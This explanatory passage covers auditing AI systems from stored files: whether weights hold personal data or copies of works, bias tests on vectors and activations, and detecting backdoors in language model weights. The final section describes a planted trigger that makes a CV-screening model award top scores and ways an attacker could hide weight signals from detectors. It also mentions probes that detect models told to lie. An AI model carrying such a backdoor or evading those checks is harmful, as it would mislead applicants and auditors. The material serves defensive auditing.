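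These rules may still change. The consultation on the guidelines runs until 30 October 2026, and the European Commission has proposed amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that affect the definition of personal data. SKW Schwarz's *Guidelines on the Anonymisation of Personal Data* (2026) reports that talks on the amendments were still under way in mid-July. Even if the law stays the same, a file can lose its anonymity. The EDPB advises holders to repeat the assessment periodically because methods improve and more outside information becomes available.

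### Whether weights contain personal data

A model's weights are harder to classify than a vector database because no number in the file belongs to one person. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) concludes that language models store no personal data. It argues that a typical tokeniser splits the name "Mia Müller" into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and that the model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", which is a fact about German rather than about Mia. The CJEU's earlier cases on personal data concerned information such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which all point to a particular person or their property. The commissioner finds no such link in tokens or in the learned relationships between them. The Danish data protection authority took a similar view in 2023 and compared a model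 to a statistical report.

Under this position, storing a model would not count as processing personal data, and people could not demand that a developer erase their data from the weights. A company could also lawfully use a model that its developer had trained unlawfully. People would keep their rights over the personal data in a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

The argument that a model holds no personal data because it stores only fragments would also exempt a CV in a text file, whose individual letters identify nobody. The information in the CV lies in the order of the letters. If a model completes "Mia Müller's phone number is" with her real number because it saw the number in training, its weights hold more than patterns of German spelling.

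The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's second argument is that extracting training data takes considerable effort. A match between an output and the training data may be a coincidence, and checking it requires the training data, which developers rarely publish. One research team reported that an extraction attack cost $200, but that figure covers 25 million queries and excludes expertise, labour and comparison with nine terabytes of text. Getting around a developer's safeguards might also be illegal in Germany. This argument is stronger than the first, but it depends on facts that can change. Two years later, the EDPB described the cost of most known techniques as no great obstacle.

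The commissioner based these conclusions on a description of how language models process text and on published research on attacks, without inspecting any model's weights. The conclusions also do not help the applicant-ranking company defend its database, because the "embeddings" in the Hamburg paper are the vectors in a model's embedding table, not vectors of people's documents.

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority, the EDPB said that authorities have to assess each model separately because personal data from training may remain "absorbed" in its parameters. For a model to be anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract a person's data directly from the model and the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries must both be insignificant for every person in the training data. Some models clearly do not meet this standard,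 such as one that a developer has tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice.

Direct extraction includes deducing personal data from the model itself with little or no use of a query interface, so the legal test covers static inspection. The EDPB also notes that measures that stop a model from repeating personal data in its answers may be ineffective against someone with direct access to the model. However, the opinion relies on published research for evidence that extraction is possible. Much of that research concerns attacks that run the model, and the opinion does not describe a way to read personal data from weights on disk.

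The opinion has support outside the EDPB. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that personal data remain personal even when they are public, so a model that memorises them from the web could be personal data. Germany's federal data protection authority used the EDPB's view as the starting point for its 2025 consultation. The law firm VISCHER adds that the prompt is the means of identification, and that how likely someone is to use such a prompt depends on the application. On this view, the same weights could be personal data in a people-search service and anonymous in a program that sorts invoices.

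The 2026 guidelines add a way to tell whether a conclusion about someone depends on that person's own data. Let D be the original data, D′ the same data without John Smith's records, and A the process that turns data into the file under examination:

```
A(D)   the file made with Smith's records
A(D′)  the file made without them
```

If someone can draw a conclusion about Smith from A(D), which was built with his records, but not from A(D′), which was built without them, the conclusion depends on those records. If they can draw it equally well from both, it comes from what is true of people like him. For a vector database, the comparison is easy, because leaving out Brandt's CV removes her vectors and doesn't change the others. For a language model, it requires training a second model without Smith's records and comparing what the two reveal. An auditor with one checkpoint has only A(D),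 and cannot produce A(D′) without the training data and a great deal of computing power. The EDPB prefers to trace how the conclusion arises, but accepts the comparison because automated processing is often too opaque to trace.

The company's duty to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR partly makes up for this. If an authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the company effectively anonymised a model, it may find that the company has failed in this duty, without having to extract anything from the model. An auditor can refute a claim of anonymity by extracting one person's address from the weights, but a failed attempt using known attacks shows only that the model resists those attacks.

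### Song lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

In November 2025, two courts considered whether a model's weights can be a copy of a work, and gave opposite answers a week apart.

In the Munich case, GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics and the models GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Munich Regional Court I largely upheld its claims. Conventus Law reports that the models had reproduced lyrics in response to very simple prompts, such as one asking for the refrain of a named song. PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) reports that the court compared the outputs with the originals and ruled out coincidence because of their length and complexity. The court inferred that the lyrics were in the models.

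German law treats a work as reproduced if it exists in a fixed physical form that can make it perceptible, even indirectly. According to the headnotes to *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the Munich court LG München I held that memorised lyrics meet this condition. OpenAI argued that GEMA should have to identify specific data inside the model, but the court disagreed. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which does not preserve a recording exactly but still allows people to hear it. The court did not need to decide exactly how the model memorised the lyrics. OpenAI also could not rely on the copyright exception for text and data mining. According to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025), the court applied the exception to preparing training material but not to training the model itself.

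Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court treated the mere possibility of reconstructing a work as infringement, even with no physical copy inside the model. This objection works better against the court's use of the word "reproduction" than against its finding of fact. If a model without web search produces a long, distinctive lyric when given only the title, the wording must come from the model. It is harder to say how much of a work a model must reproduce, and how reliably, to count as containing a copy.

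OpenAI decided to appeal, and there appears to have been no appeal judgment by early October 2026. On 31 July 2026, the same Munich court extended its approach to music, ordering the operator of a music generator not to store five musical works and the refrain of a sixth as parameters in a model in Germany. Each violation carries a fine of up to €250,000. The order (Gesetze Bayern, 2026) is consistent with GEMA's suit against the music service Suno before the same chamber.

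In the London case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, over its photographs. Getty withdrew its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. This left a claim of secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in infringing copies made elsewhere. According to IRIS Merlin, Getty had to show that Stability had imported or dealt in the model, that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew or had reason to believe this.

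Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that a model can be an article, but held that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy". According to the passage SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes, this is because training on Getty's photographs changes the weights, but the trained model does not store any of the photographs. Her finding is therefore about how training produces weights, whereas the Munich court compared particular outputs with particular works.

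The outcomes differ partly because the claimants made different arguments. GEMA had to convince the court that certain models contained certain lyrics. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, summarises Getty's argument as a claim that making the weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability had made them in the UK, which did not require the model to store a photograph. Both courts may have been right about the models before them, because one model may memorise well-known lyrics while another retains no recognisable photograph. However, the courts applied different legal tests, and neither judgment shows how the other court would have decided its case.

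In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, saying that no court had previously considered what "infringing copy" means for an AI model. Getty argues that an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal appears not to have issued a judgment as of early October 2026.

### Proving a copy from the file alone

The evidence that satisfied the Munich court came from prompts, which an auditor who has only files cannot use. The court did not require anyone to find the lyrics in the parameters. If the checkpoint is complete and the auditor has permission to run it, asking for a few songs by name would produce far stronger evidence than a long study of the weights. The auditor would have to keep web search off, since otherwise the lyrics might come from a website.

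The London test looks better suited to static inspection because it depends on whether the weights store a work. But failing to find a photograph in the weights would show little, because traces of one image could be spread across many numbers. If Getty wins its appeal, the contents of the weights may hardly matter. The court would need to know whether making the weights involved copying Getty's photographs, and the evidence for that is in training records.

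An auditor can establish where the file was. The Munich orders concern storage in Germany. In the London case, the weights entered the UK only with the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion, while the web version ran on servers abroad (Taylor Wessing, 2026). A checkpoint on a British company's laptop could therefore be evidence of import, even though it contains the same numbers as the copy on the foreign server.

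None of these rulings concerns embeddings, but the Munich court's reasoning could apply to some embeddings. The comparison with an MP3 file fits an embedding better than it fits model weights, because an embedding, like an MP3, encodes one item. If a company stores embeddings of short passages from song lyrics and an inversion tool recovers the words, the vector would be a fixed object from which people can make the lyrics perceptible again. Before drawing that conclusion, the auditor would need the same control as for CVs, which is to run the tool on the vector of an unrelated text. If the tool still produces the lyrics, the copy may be in the auditor's tool and not in the company's database.

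## Looking for bias and protected traits in vectors

Even if every vector in the applicant database is personal data, the regulator still does not know whether the company ranks women and men fairly. An auditor can look for evidence in the files by measuring whether the vectors for women's names lie closer to those for words about family than to those for words about careers, or by testing whether the network's saved activations reveal an applicant's sex. The auditor can do both without running the audited model, but neither test measures the ranking itself.

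### Measuring associations between words

The standard measure of bias in word vectors is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). They applied it to vectors trained on web text and found a range of the biases that psychologists measure in people with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly someone pairs words. WEAT suits embeddings that give each word one fixed vector, including the embedding table in a language model's checkpoint.

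WEAT uses two lists of target words, X and Y, such as men's and women's names, and two lists of attribute words, A and B, such as career and family words. The score s measures how much closer a word w is to A than to B. The effect size d is the mean score for X minus the mean score for Y, divided by the standard deviation (SD) of the scores across both target lists.

```
s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over a in A  −  mean of cos(w, b) over b in B

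d = ( mean of s(x, A, B) over x in X  −  mean of s(y, A, B) over y in Y )
    / SD of s(w, A, B) over all w in X and Y
```

The following example uses invented two-number vectors, with one career word, "salary", at (1, 0) and one family word, "home", at (0, 1).

| Name | Vector | Cosine with "salary" | Cosine with "home" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Paul | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
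| Amy | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Lisa | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The men's names average 0.44 and the women's −0.44, a difference of 0.88. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.50, gives a d of 1.76. The maximum d is 2 when the two lists are equally long.

To estimate how easily chance could produce such a difference, a permutation test divides the same names into two equal groups in every possible way. Four names allow six divisions, and only the original one gives a difference of at least 0.88, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. This is weak evidence, although the effect size is close to its maximum. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) warns that a large effect size does not guarantee statistical significance. The original test has eight names on each side, which allows 12,870 divisions and therefore much smaller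 p-values.

The effect size also doesn't measure how strong the associations are. If all four scores in the table were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.76, so an auditor should report the difference in means as well.

The choice of words can distort the result. The Spanish version of WEAT was translated literally from the English one and kept names such as "Amy", which are uncommon in Spanish-speaking countries and suggest a higher social class there. Its nouns for science and art, such as "ciencia" and "escultura", were nearly all grammatically feminine, and words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors whatever they mean. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, had to rebuild the lists before they could use the test. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) adds that,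 according to a 2019 proof, WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

### Association scores and biased decisions

Researchers first used WEAT to show that text carries human biases, and only later to predict bias in systems built on word vectors. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether WEAT can predict that bias. They trained word vectors with two common algorithms, word2vec and fastText, then made the vectors more or less biased by changing either the training text or the finished vectors. They used each version in a system that performed a task. Across hundreds of trained models, they compared the vectors' WEAT score with the system's difference in performance between groups.

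One task was coreference, or working out whom a pronoun refers to, such as whether "she" is the nurse or the farmer. WEAT scores had a moderate positive correlation with bias in this task for word2vec, but no significant correlation for fastText. For English hate speech detection, the overall data showed no relationship between WEAT scores and bias. When the finished vectors were moved, WEAT scores had a moderate positive correlation with differences in recall, the share of hateful messages the system caught. When the training text was changed instead, the correlation was negative. For gender bias in Spanish hate speech detection, no condition gave a positive correlation.

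Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are hateful. In the unmodified English system that used fastText vectors, it was 10 points higher for messages about men than for messages about women. With word2vec vectors trained on the same kind of tweets, it was 4 points lower for messages about men.

Word lists that did not match the task may explain some of these poor correlations, but not all of them. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words from the task data. The correlation for coreference rose to between moderate and high, but the one for hate speech stayed weak or absent. Even when WEAT was zero, the coreference system performed differently on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, by about 0.1 on a combined measure of precision and recall.

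*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure of bias in a language model. The measure correlated strongly with biased behaviour when researchers computed both on the same dataset, but it explained only 2.5% of the variation in behaviour when they computed it on a different dataset.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on hiring. It tested eight language models on Chilean surnames. The models first divided 100 probability points among levels of social status for each surname. Seven of the eight gave significantly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones, and Gemini 3.6 Flash had the largest gap, at 62 points. The models then scored 192 invented profiles of people seeking university places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid, with only the name changed.

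In five of the eight models, including Gemini, the effect of an elite surname on scores was within 0.10 standard deviations of zero, a margin fixed in advance. Results for the other three were imprecise or borderline. The correlation between association and effect on decisions was 0.20, but with only eight models, the true value could lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Qwen 3.7 Max scored the same applicants 2.7 to 5.8 points lower when any surname was visible, an effect that a test for elite associations would not have measured.

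This experiment measured associations by prompting the models, so it is not direct evidence about vectors. It also does not show that language models are unbiased in hiring. Abdullah X cites earlier studies in which changing only the applicant's name altered hiring or salary recommendations.

An association score is nearly the same as the decision when the company also stores a vector for each job advertisement and ranks applicants by the cosine between their CV's vector and the advertisement's. An auditor who compares these cosines for women and men is measuring the ranking directly. But the auditor needs the company's code or documentation to know that it ranks applicants this way.

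### Bias that survives its removal

A company might respond to a bad WEAT score by editing its vectors until the score improves. One well-known method calculates a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she" and removes it from the vector of every word that should be neutral. Another trains new vectors that hold most of the gender information in the last number of each vector, which users can then drop.

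In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined vectors from both methods. They used the original vectors to pick the 500 most male-associated and 500 most female-associated words. They excluded words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They had an algorithm sort the edited vectors into two clusters without gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict each word's original association, and tested it on 4,000 others.

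| Test | Direction removed: before | Direction removed: after | Trained to isolate gender: ordinary vectors | Trained to isolate gender: new vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original association | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

The information survives because the edit changes a word's relation to "he" and "she" but barely changes most of its similarities to other words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". When Gonen and Goldberg ran WEAT with people's names, the associations with family, arts and science all remained significant at the 5% level for both sets of vectors.

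An auditor who checks only the gender direction could therefore approve vectors from which a later program can still learn gender. Gonen and Goldberg mention a CV classifier that learns to favour men from stereotypical cues in past decisions, without data on anyone's sex. Their experiments show that the cues are available to such a classifier, but did not include training one on CVs.

### Training a probe on saved activations

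Gonen and Goldberg's classifier is an example of a probe. An auditor can train one on the ranking network's activations if the company saved them and if the auditor knows the sex of enough of the applicants. Let h be the vector of activations that one layer produced for one applicant. The simplest common probe is logistic regression:

```
P(woman | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v·h + b)))
```

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight in v, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability that the applicant is a woman. Training adjusts v and b until the probabilities fit the known labels as well as possible. The vector v is a direction in the space of activations, and moving along it raises the probability.

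The auditor has to test the probe on applicants who were not in its training data, because a logistic probe with 768 activations per applicant can usually fit any labels for up to 769 people perfectly, even random ones. Accuracy on new applicants can also be misleading. If 80% of them are men, a probe that always predicts "man" is right 80% of the time. Many studies therefore report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen woman above a randomly chosen man, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

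A probe may also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check in which the same kind of probe learns meaningless labels. In a test of whether vectors encode parts of speech, for example, the control gives each distinct word a random part of speech and keeps it the same throughout. The difference between the two accuracies is called selectivity:

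```
selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels
```

If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the control, much of its accuracy may come from recognising individual words. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech had a larger gap between these two scores than small neural networks with similar accuracy on the real labels.

The same problem arises in an applicant archive if people applied more than once. A probe could memorise an applicant's label from one application and reproduce it for another, so the auditor should give each person one random label and measure how well a control probe learns these labels. Better still, the auditor should put all of a person's applications in either the training data or the test data.

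If most applicants for nursing posts are women, a probe that detects nursing applications will also seem to detect sex. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had a similar problem, because they could score well just by detecting where in a model's written reasoning an activation came from. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. An auditor could likewise train a control probe on sex labels shuffled among applicants for the same job.

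Results from a control can be misleading, however. One probing method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74% on random part-of-speech labels, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. Vectors can still help a probe predict random labels, because a vector that identifies a word lets the probe look up that word's label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internals, therefore treats low selectivity as inconclusive.

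### Encoded but not used

A ranking network may encode sex without using it, just as the small distance network encoded which input was larger. Two small networks with the same hidden layer show the difference between encoding a trait and using it. Let e be an applicant's years of experience, at least 1, and let s be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man.

```
h1 = ReLU(e + s)
h2 = ReLU(e − s)

Network A:  y = h1 + h2
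Network B:  y = h1 + 2·h2
```

A woman with five years of experience produces the activations (6, 4), and a man with the same experience produces (5, 5). In both networks, h1 − h2 is 2 for every woman and 0 for every man, so a probe can identify sex without error. Network A gives both applicants a score of 10. Network B gives the man 15 and the woman 14, so with a cut-off of 15 it rejects only her.

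The saved activations from A and B would be identical, so an auditor could not use any probe on them to find out which company discriminates. The outgoing weights do show this, because the sex terms cancel in A and leave −s in B, but an auditor can see it only because these networks are small enough to read.

A network can also discriminate without receiving anyone's sex. Suppose network C accepts everyone except applicants who have had a career break of more than a year, and 60% of the women but only 10% of the men have had one. It therefore accepts 40% of women and 90% of men. If its only saved activation records whether an applicant has had such a break, and there are equal numbers of women and men, the best possible probe for sex is right 75% of the time. An auditor who ranked the networks by probe accuracy would be more worried about A, which treats equally experienced women and men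 alike, than about C. Comparing selection rates, as some statutory bias audits do, would reveal the disparity in C's decisions.

### Testing use by removing a direction

An intervention can test whether a network uses what a probe finds. The auditor removes the probe's direction from an applicant's activations and observes whether the decision changes. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, the altered activations are:

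```
h′ = h − (v·h) v
```

In networks A and B, the direction that separates women from men is (1, −1)/√2. Removing it changes the woman's activations from (6, 4) to (5, 5). Her score stays at 10 in network A and rises from 14 to 15 in network B. The sex information therefore lowered her score in B and had no effect in A.

The auditor cannot do this with the archive alone. The company saved the score for (6, 4), and someone has to compute the score for (5, 5). In these networks that takes one addition, but in a deep network it means running all the model's remaining layers, which requires the weights and permission to run them.

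The auditor also needs to check the result. If the decision stays the same, the network may still be using sex information that the edit left behind, as Gonen and Goldberg's results suggest, so the auditor should train a new probe on the altered activations and see whether it can still predict sex. If the decision changes, any disturbance of that size might have had the same effect, so the auditor should also remove random directions for comparison. Neither check is enough for Network C, whose activations predict sex only through career breaks. Removing that direction changes decisions without showing whether the network responds to sex or to the break.

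If an auditor can run the whole system, it is easier to change the name on a CV and compare the scores, as Abdullah X did. This tests the decision directly and requires no probe. But it shows only the effect of what the auditor changes. Changing the name on Lena Brandt's CV, for example, would leave any career break in place.

### How much access, data and computing power an auditor needs

Auditors often ask for access to activations because they assume that seeing more of a model makes for a better audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this assumption in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by training probes to perform three audit tasks. For each task, they varied how much of the model the probe could access and how many queries and parameters it had.

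| | Estimating a fairness gap | Detecting manipulated responses | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Least access | Yes-or-no prediction | Yes-or-no prediction | Text of the reply |
| Further access | Raw score, then three hidden layers | Raw score, then three hidden layers | Word probabilities, then hidden states at six depths |
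| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | From 1 to 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each language model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Measure | Average error of the estimate | AUROC | AUROC |

The fairness gap was the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained the classifiers on synthetic data with five inputs, one of which was group membership, and rewarded or penalised the gap during training so that its size varied widely. The probe had to estimate the gap from a set of queries and a classifier's responses, and was tested on classifiers not used to train it.

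Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the outputs, and the main difficulty is estimating two averages from a small sample, which access to the hidden layers does not enlarge. If an auditor counts acceptances and the true rate is 50% in both groups, the standard error of the estimated gap is 50 percentage points with four queries and 10 with a hundred.

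In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answered the auditor's query with the classifier's response to a different input, one with the opposite prediction but similar confidence. When the probe had only the yes-or-no prediction, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the probe's size. Averaged over all query counts and probe sizes, the raw score added 0.08 to AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely helped beyond the smallest sizes.

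How much access helps in this task depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When Goyal and colleagues had the developer substitute the nearest input with the opposite prediction, without matching the confidence, the raw score alone was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly.

For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used existing transcripts in which a system prompt told a language model to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the system prompt. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 100 transcripts and that one hidden layer, the probes reached 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts and the hidden layer, they reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035,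 and plain logistic regression did about as well as the best neural probes.

Those scores did not carry over to other kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie the probes were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. When models gave wrong answers to dangerous multiple-choice questions, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly have detected the instruction to lie, which affects the activations even though it is not part of the probe's input. An auditor whose lie detector scores 0.99 in testing could therefore miss most of the lies that matter in practice.

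Three tasks are a narrow basis for general rules, and two of them involve tiny classifiers on synthetic data. Goyal and colleagues also study access only up to activations and leave weights to future work, so their results do not show how much a checkpoint would add to an audit. Auditing games with planted objectives address that question more directly.

Applying the results to stored files requires more caution. In the two classifier tasks, the activations came from the auditor's own queries, and for the fairness gap each set was split evenly between the two groups. In the lie task, Goyal and colleagues also ran the language models, replaying existing transcripts to obtain the activations. An archive covers only inputs that someone else chose, and the auditor cannot add more. If the company behind network C saved activations only for applicants who got past the career-break rule, everyone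 in the archive would have been accepted, and the measured gap between women and men would be zero instead of the real 50 percentage points. Access to every hidden layer would not correct this.

To compare selection rates for women and men, an auditor should ask for a record of every application, with the decision and the applicant's sex, before asking for activations. With a random sample of 1,000 women and 1,000 men from that record, the auditor can estimate the gap in selection rates without a probe, with a standard error of at most about 2.2 percentage points.

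## Searching a language model's weights for hidden behaviour

A record of past decisions cannot reveal behaviour that no past applicant triggered. Suppose the applicant-ranking company switches to a language model from a public repository, and someone has trained that model to give the top score to any CV that mentions a "Norling certificate". The company's selection rates look ordinary until an applicant submits such a CV. This kind of planted behaviour, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, is called a backdoor.

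Suppose a model that screens CVs has a backdoor activated by a trigger phrase. An auditor who tests the model on sample CVs will miss the backdoor unless one of them contains the phrase. But inserting the backdoor changed the model's weights, so the auditor may be able to find signs of tampering there without guessing the phrase.

A backdoor consists of ordinary weights, so it contains no code for a malware scanner to recognise. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can also hide malicious code in a model file, where it runs when someone loads the file. Malware scanners are the first line of defence against such code, so an auditor should scan a checkpoint before opening it.

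### Signals in the weights

The simplest signal is the size of the weights, measured by the norm of each weight matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm rises if someone amplifies the matrix, but it doesn't show whether the increase is spread evenly or serves a single purpose.

Singular values do show this. A weight matrix turns one vector into another, and it can always be split into separate channels. Each channel takes the input's component along one direction v, multiplies it by a gain σ, called a singular value, and adds the result to the output along one direction u.

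```
W = σ1·u1·v1ᵀ + σ2·u2·v2ᵀ + …      with σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ … ≥ 0

norm          = √(σ1² + σ2² + …)
concentration = σ1 / (σ1 + σ2 + …)
```

For example, a matrix with singular values 2, 2, 2 and 2 has a norm of 4.0 and a concentration of 0.25. A matrix with singular values 3.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 has the same norm, to one decimal place, but a concentration of 0.72. A backdoor may need one strong channel to signal that the trigger is present, which would raise the concentration. A model without a backdoor may also have a dominant channel for other reasons, so high concentration is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that a backdoor exists.

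Singular values are well suited to screening adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how an existing model behaves. The most common kind, LoRA, stores the change to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a LoRA adapter of rank 8 needs 16,000 numbers instead of a million, and its change has at most eight channels. People share thousands of adapters through public repositories, and running each one on test inputs is impractical when nobody knows the trigger. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* therefore measures how concentrated an adapter's singular values are, their entropy (which is highest when all are equal) and the shape of their distribution. The method, tested on 500 adapters, flags those that deviate from the normal pattern.

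A LoRA adapter already isolates the changes made to a model's weights. If a model has no adapter, an auditor can subtract the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect model. *Watch the Weights* (2025) analyses such differences in popular open models. In OLMo, a language model whose training data is public, it traced several behaviours found this way to ShareGPT, one of the datasets used in later training.

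*Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* describes how this approach can detect when a backdoor is being used. The main channels of the weight difference tend to correspond to behaviours the model gained in further training, so a monitor compares them with the model's activations during a conversation. Finding the channels doesn't require running the model, but monitoring does. An auditor with saved activations from the right layer could make the same comparison later, but only for the conversations those activations came from.

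Subtracting a base model's weights from the audited model's works only with the right base model. If the base model has the same backdoor, the backdoor disappears from the difference. If the two models come from separate training runs, their hidden units will usually be in different orders, so the difference will be large everywhere. Han and colleagues describe methods that reorder one model's units to match another's before comparing them.

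An attacker could also disguise some of these signals. Reordering hidden units leaves norms and singular values unchanged, but rescaling the units changes both. In an attention head, the "value" and "output" weights carry information from one position in the text to another. An attacker could multiply the value weights by an invertible matrix and the output weights by its inverse to change both sets of singular values without changing what the model does. An auditor can guard against this by examining the product of the two weight matrices, which stays the same.

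If a token never appears in the training data, its row in the embedding table stays close to its random starting values, like the weights for unused cells in the game-playing networks. Vocabularies include special tokens that ordinary text rarely or never contains. If the row for one of these tokens looks trained, the token probably appeared in the training data, and an auditor can ask why it was there.

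### Why a detector can miss a new kind of backdoor

To combine the signals, an auditor can collect files known to be clean and files known to contain backdoors, calculate the same statistics for each, and fit a classifier. Logistic regression works here as it did for probes, with weight statistics as inputs instead of activations. The auditor then chooses a score above which a file counts as suspicious. *Weight Oracles* cites a 2024 study by Huster and colleagues in which simple linear classifiers of this kind detected backdoors in several types of model.

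Such a classifier learns what distinguishes its example backdoors from its clean files. If all the example backdoors rely on attention, the classifier will rely mostly on attention statistics, and a backdoor that uses another part of the network may get a normal score. *Weight Oracles* reports that Pitzalis and colleagues found this problem in adapters in 2026, when detectors that performed well on familiar attacks performed worse on new ones.

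*Weight Oracles* demonstrates the problem on tiny transformers that read four tokens and assign one of ten classes. The researchers planted four kinds of backdoor:

- **Standard:** the trigger is the first token, so attention has to carry its effect to the last position, where the network forms its answer.
- **Disguised:** the trigger is also the first token, but training penalised unusual values of the statistics that the hand-made detectors use.
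- **Last position:** the trigger is the last token, so its effect can largely bypass attention.
- **Faint:** the trigger is the first token, but the backdoor had a fiftieth of the usual weight in training. It typically works only 40% to 90% of the time.

The table gives the AUROC of two hand-made detectors and of the "oracle", a language model trained to read weights.

| Backdoor | Overall norm | Attention statistics | Oracle |
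|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Disguised | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Last position | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Faint | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The attention statistics outperformed the oracle on standard backdoors but were no better than guessing on last-position and faint ones. The oracle's worst result was much better than theirs. An auditor who had tested the attention statistics only on standard backdoors would have had good reason to trust them. If the mixed test had 50 backdoored models, like the paper's main test, each row covers only about a dozen of them, so small differences in the table mean little.

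### A language model trained on harmless faults

The oracle is a further-trained version of Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with three billion parameters. The researchers cut each weight matrix of the target network into rows. A learned layer converts each row of 8 or 16 numbers into a vector of 2,048 numbers, the size Qwen uses for a word, and adds a label for the matrix it came from. The oracle receives these vectors followed by a question in plain English, such as whether the network has dead neurons, and chooses a short answer from a fixed list.

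Training used about 4,400 small transformers, none of which had a backdoor, so the method doesn't need a collection of known backdoors. Some of the transformers were clean, and the rest had deliberate but harmless faults, such as silenced units, random noise or amplified attention weights. To test a new network, the researchers asked the oracle 13 questions about signs of abnormality and combined the answers into one score. A typical clean network scored −55.5 and an obviously backdoored one +93.5. The hardest case, a backdoor that had barely changed the weights, scored −56.5, slightly lower than the typical clean network.

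In a test on 50 clean networks and 50 with standard backdoors, the oracle reached an AUROC of 0.93, averaged over five runs. On a mixture of all four kinds, it reached 0.81.

As the paper acknowledges, the test backdoors closely resembled one of the training faults, which made a network favour a certain class whenever a certain token appeared in any position. All the test backdoors had one-token triggers and a single target class, so the results do not show whether the oracle would detect a backdoor triggered by a topic or a style of writing.

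It is also unclear how much a language model contributes. A linear probe on the oracle's early layers already reached an AUROC of 0.88, and the researchers did not test whether a smaller detector trained on the same faults would do as well.

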